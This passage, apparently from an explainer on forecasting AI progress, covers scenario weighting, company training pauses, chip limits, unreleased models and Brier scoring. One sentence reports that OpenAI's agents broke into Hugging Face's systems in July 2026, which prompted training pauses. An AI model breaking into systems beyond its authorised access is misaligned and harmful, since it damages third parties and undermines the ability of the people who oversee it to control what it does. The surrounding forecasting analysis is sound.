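The next step is to decide how likely each scenario is. Forecasters who assumed a return to older, slower rates have recently done badly, as Todd found with his own forecasts, which is a reason to give the unchanged pace substantial weight. On the other hand, the remaining tasks are probably harder, some may be impossible, and the March-to-October gain may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate. As an illustration, give the unchanged pace 40%, half the pace 35% and a quarter of the pace 25%. The chance of exceeding 60% is then

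0.40 × 97% + 0.35 × 55% + 0.25 × 21% ≈ 63%

Other weights give quite different answers:

| Weight on the same pace | Weight on half | Weight on a quarter | Chance of exceeding 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 81% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 63% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 58% |
| 15% | 35% | 50% | 44% |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from the slowest scenario to the fastest raises the forecast by 7.6 points. Two people who forecast 81% and 44% may therefore agree about the data and disagree only about how long a seven-month trend will last.

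Leaving out the scatter would make the forecast far too sensitive to the exact threshold. Progress at half the recent pace leads to 62%, just above the threshold, so a forecaster who treated each scenario as exact would count that one as a certain "yes" and get an overall probability of 75%. Raising the threshold to 65% would cut that probability to 40%. With scatter included, the same change lowers the probability only from 63% to 55%.

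This question is a poor test of whether progress is sudden, because agents would very probably pass 60% even at the recent pace. If the log-odds rose at 1.9 times that pace, agents would finish about 97% of the tasks. A threshold of about 93% would distinguish the two paces in theory, but a few impossible requests could keep even an excellent agent below it. Tasks that take several days would make a better test, because agents still mostly fail at them.

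The three scenarios also leave out anything faster than the recent pace. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which is a reason to give a faster scenario little weight. Adding one would barely change this particular forecast, since a "yes" is already close to certain if the recent pace continues.

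### Pauses and withheld releases

Both examples assume that a trend will continue, but companies can deliberately interrupt it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, and Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October.

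These interruptions slow progress less than their length suggests. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the computing power that its reinforcement learning teams used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week. OpenAI found that the teams' use of other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop, because researchers had moved their experiments instead of stopping them. A pause that covers only the strongest model would therefore slow growth in the best ECI score more than it would slow research in general.

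A company that withholds a model can also release a successor soon after. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model. At 15 ECI points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points.

The timing of an ordinary release can change the measured one-year gain by more than that. On 7 August 2026, the best ECI score was 12.5 points higher than a year earlier. Four weeks later, GPT-6 Astra came out and raised the one-year gain to 17 points. A forecaster can reduce this problem by predicting the average of the best scores on several dates, or the date when a model will first reach 182, instead of the best score on one day.

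Longer pauses are possible in 2027. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's staff have already moved some of their effort to safety and alignment, where the time they recorded rose by 77% between January and September, according to the company.

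A forecaster can make the forecast conditional, so that it doesn't count if a company pauses. This makes it more informative about the technology, but the question then has to define a pause, for instance as 60 days without training the company's strongest model. An unconditional forecast, which includes the chance of a pause in the probability, is more useful to someone who has to plan for 2027.

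For an unconditional forecast, suppose there is a 25% chance that a disruption sets OpenAI back three months. If it happens, the three scenarios lead to 74%, 55% and 45%, and the chance of exceeding 60% drops from 63% to 51%. Weighting the cases with and without a disruption by their probabilities gives an overall chance of 60%. A moderate chance of a moderate pause therefore affects the forecast much less than the weights on the three scenarios do. The adjustment should cover only disruptions beyond those of 2026, because the trend from March to October already includes the summer's restrictions.

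### Limits on chips and power

Agents at OpenAI are using far more computing power than they did a few months ago. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar. iXBT reports that agents' combined running time per researcher had grown 11-fold, from about 4 hours a day to about 46.

That growth can't last. If use kept rising by 60% a month, the median researcher would use nearly $700,000 worth of agents a day by October 2027. If success rates rose partly because researchers ran more agents for longer, those rates should rise more slowly once OpenAI can no longer supply the extra chips. OpenAI expects that computing power may hold back research more as other bottlenecks shrink. An electricity shortage would have a similar effect, since a new data centre can't run its chips without power.

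In a chip shortage, researchers would probably cut some of their experiments before they cut their use of coding agents. When OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. Success rates on delegated tasks could therefore keep rising even if new models arrived more slowly. A forecaster who expects a chip shortage might lower the ECI forecast but leave the OpenAI forecast almost unchanged.

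### Models that the public can't use

The fastest progress may happen in unreleased models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 includes Model 4, an internal Anthropic model, while the released Claude Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. He adds that the early version of Model 3 that METR tested was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

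A longer delay between training and release could hide an acceleration. At 1.9 times the recent trend, the best models gain about seven ECI points every three months. If companies held their models back three months longer in 2027 than in 2026, the public score in September would be about 188 instead of 195, halfway down to the steady forecast. With steady progress, the same delay would lower the score by almost four points to 178, which would look like a slowdown.

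A question about public models is therefore a good test of what customers will be able to use, but a weaker test of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Testing that would require dated scores for internal models, which only the companies and their invited evaluators have. OpenAI has said that it plans to keep reporting its progress, but a company can stop publishing when the figures become embarrassing or commercially sensitive. If many questions that depend on these figures never resolve, the ones that do may give too favourable a picture.

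### Scoring the answer

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a confident forecaster gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's agents will pass the 60% threshold, and a cautious one gives 60%:

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
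|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confident forecaster loses much more by being wrong than they gain by being right. Across many questions, forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. If events of this kind happen 63% of the time, someone who always says 63% averages 0.233 (lower is better), the cautious forecaster 0.234 and the confident one 0.306.

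Yet on any single question, the confident forecaster, though worse, has a 63% chance of beating the cautious one, because the event is more likely to happen than not. It would take about 50 independent questions for the cautious forecaster to score better overall around 95% of the time.

Most measures of AI agents depend on the same few models and tend to move together, so one year can't provide 50 independent questions about agents. Asking about 20 benchmarks instead of two would make the score look more precise without adding much evidence about who forecasts better.

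The Brier score also gives no credit for near misses. If OpenAI's agents finish 59% of the tasks, someone who predicted that they would pass 60% gets the same score as if the agents had stayed at 35%. Asking about several thresholds, such as 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and averaging the scores gives some credit for being close. It also helps to score a simple rule, such as "the recent trend will continue", alongside the forecasters. A forecaster who can't beat that rule over several years has added nothing to it.

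### Questions to ask about any forecast

- What exactly will be measured, and does it concern released models or internal ones?
- What would the result be if the recent trend continued, and when does that trend start?
- Which result would show that the forecast was wrong?
- Who will publish the result, and what happens if they change the test or stop publishing?
- Does the forecast still count if a company pauses training or withholds a model?
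- How likely is each scenario behind the forecast, and how much does the answer change with different weights?
- Would someone with the opposite view give a clearly different probability?
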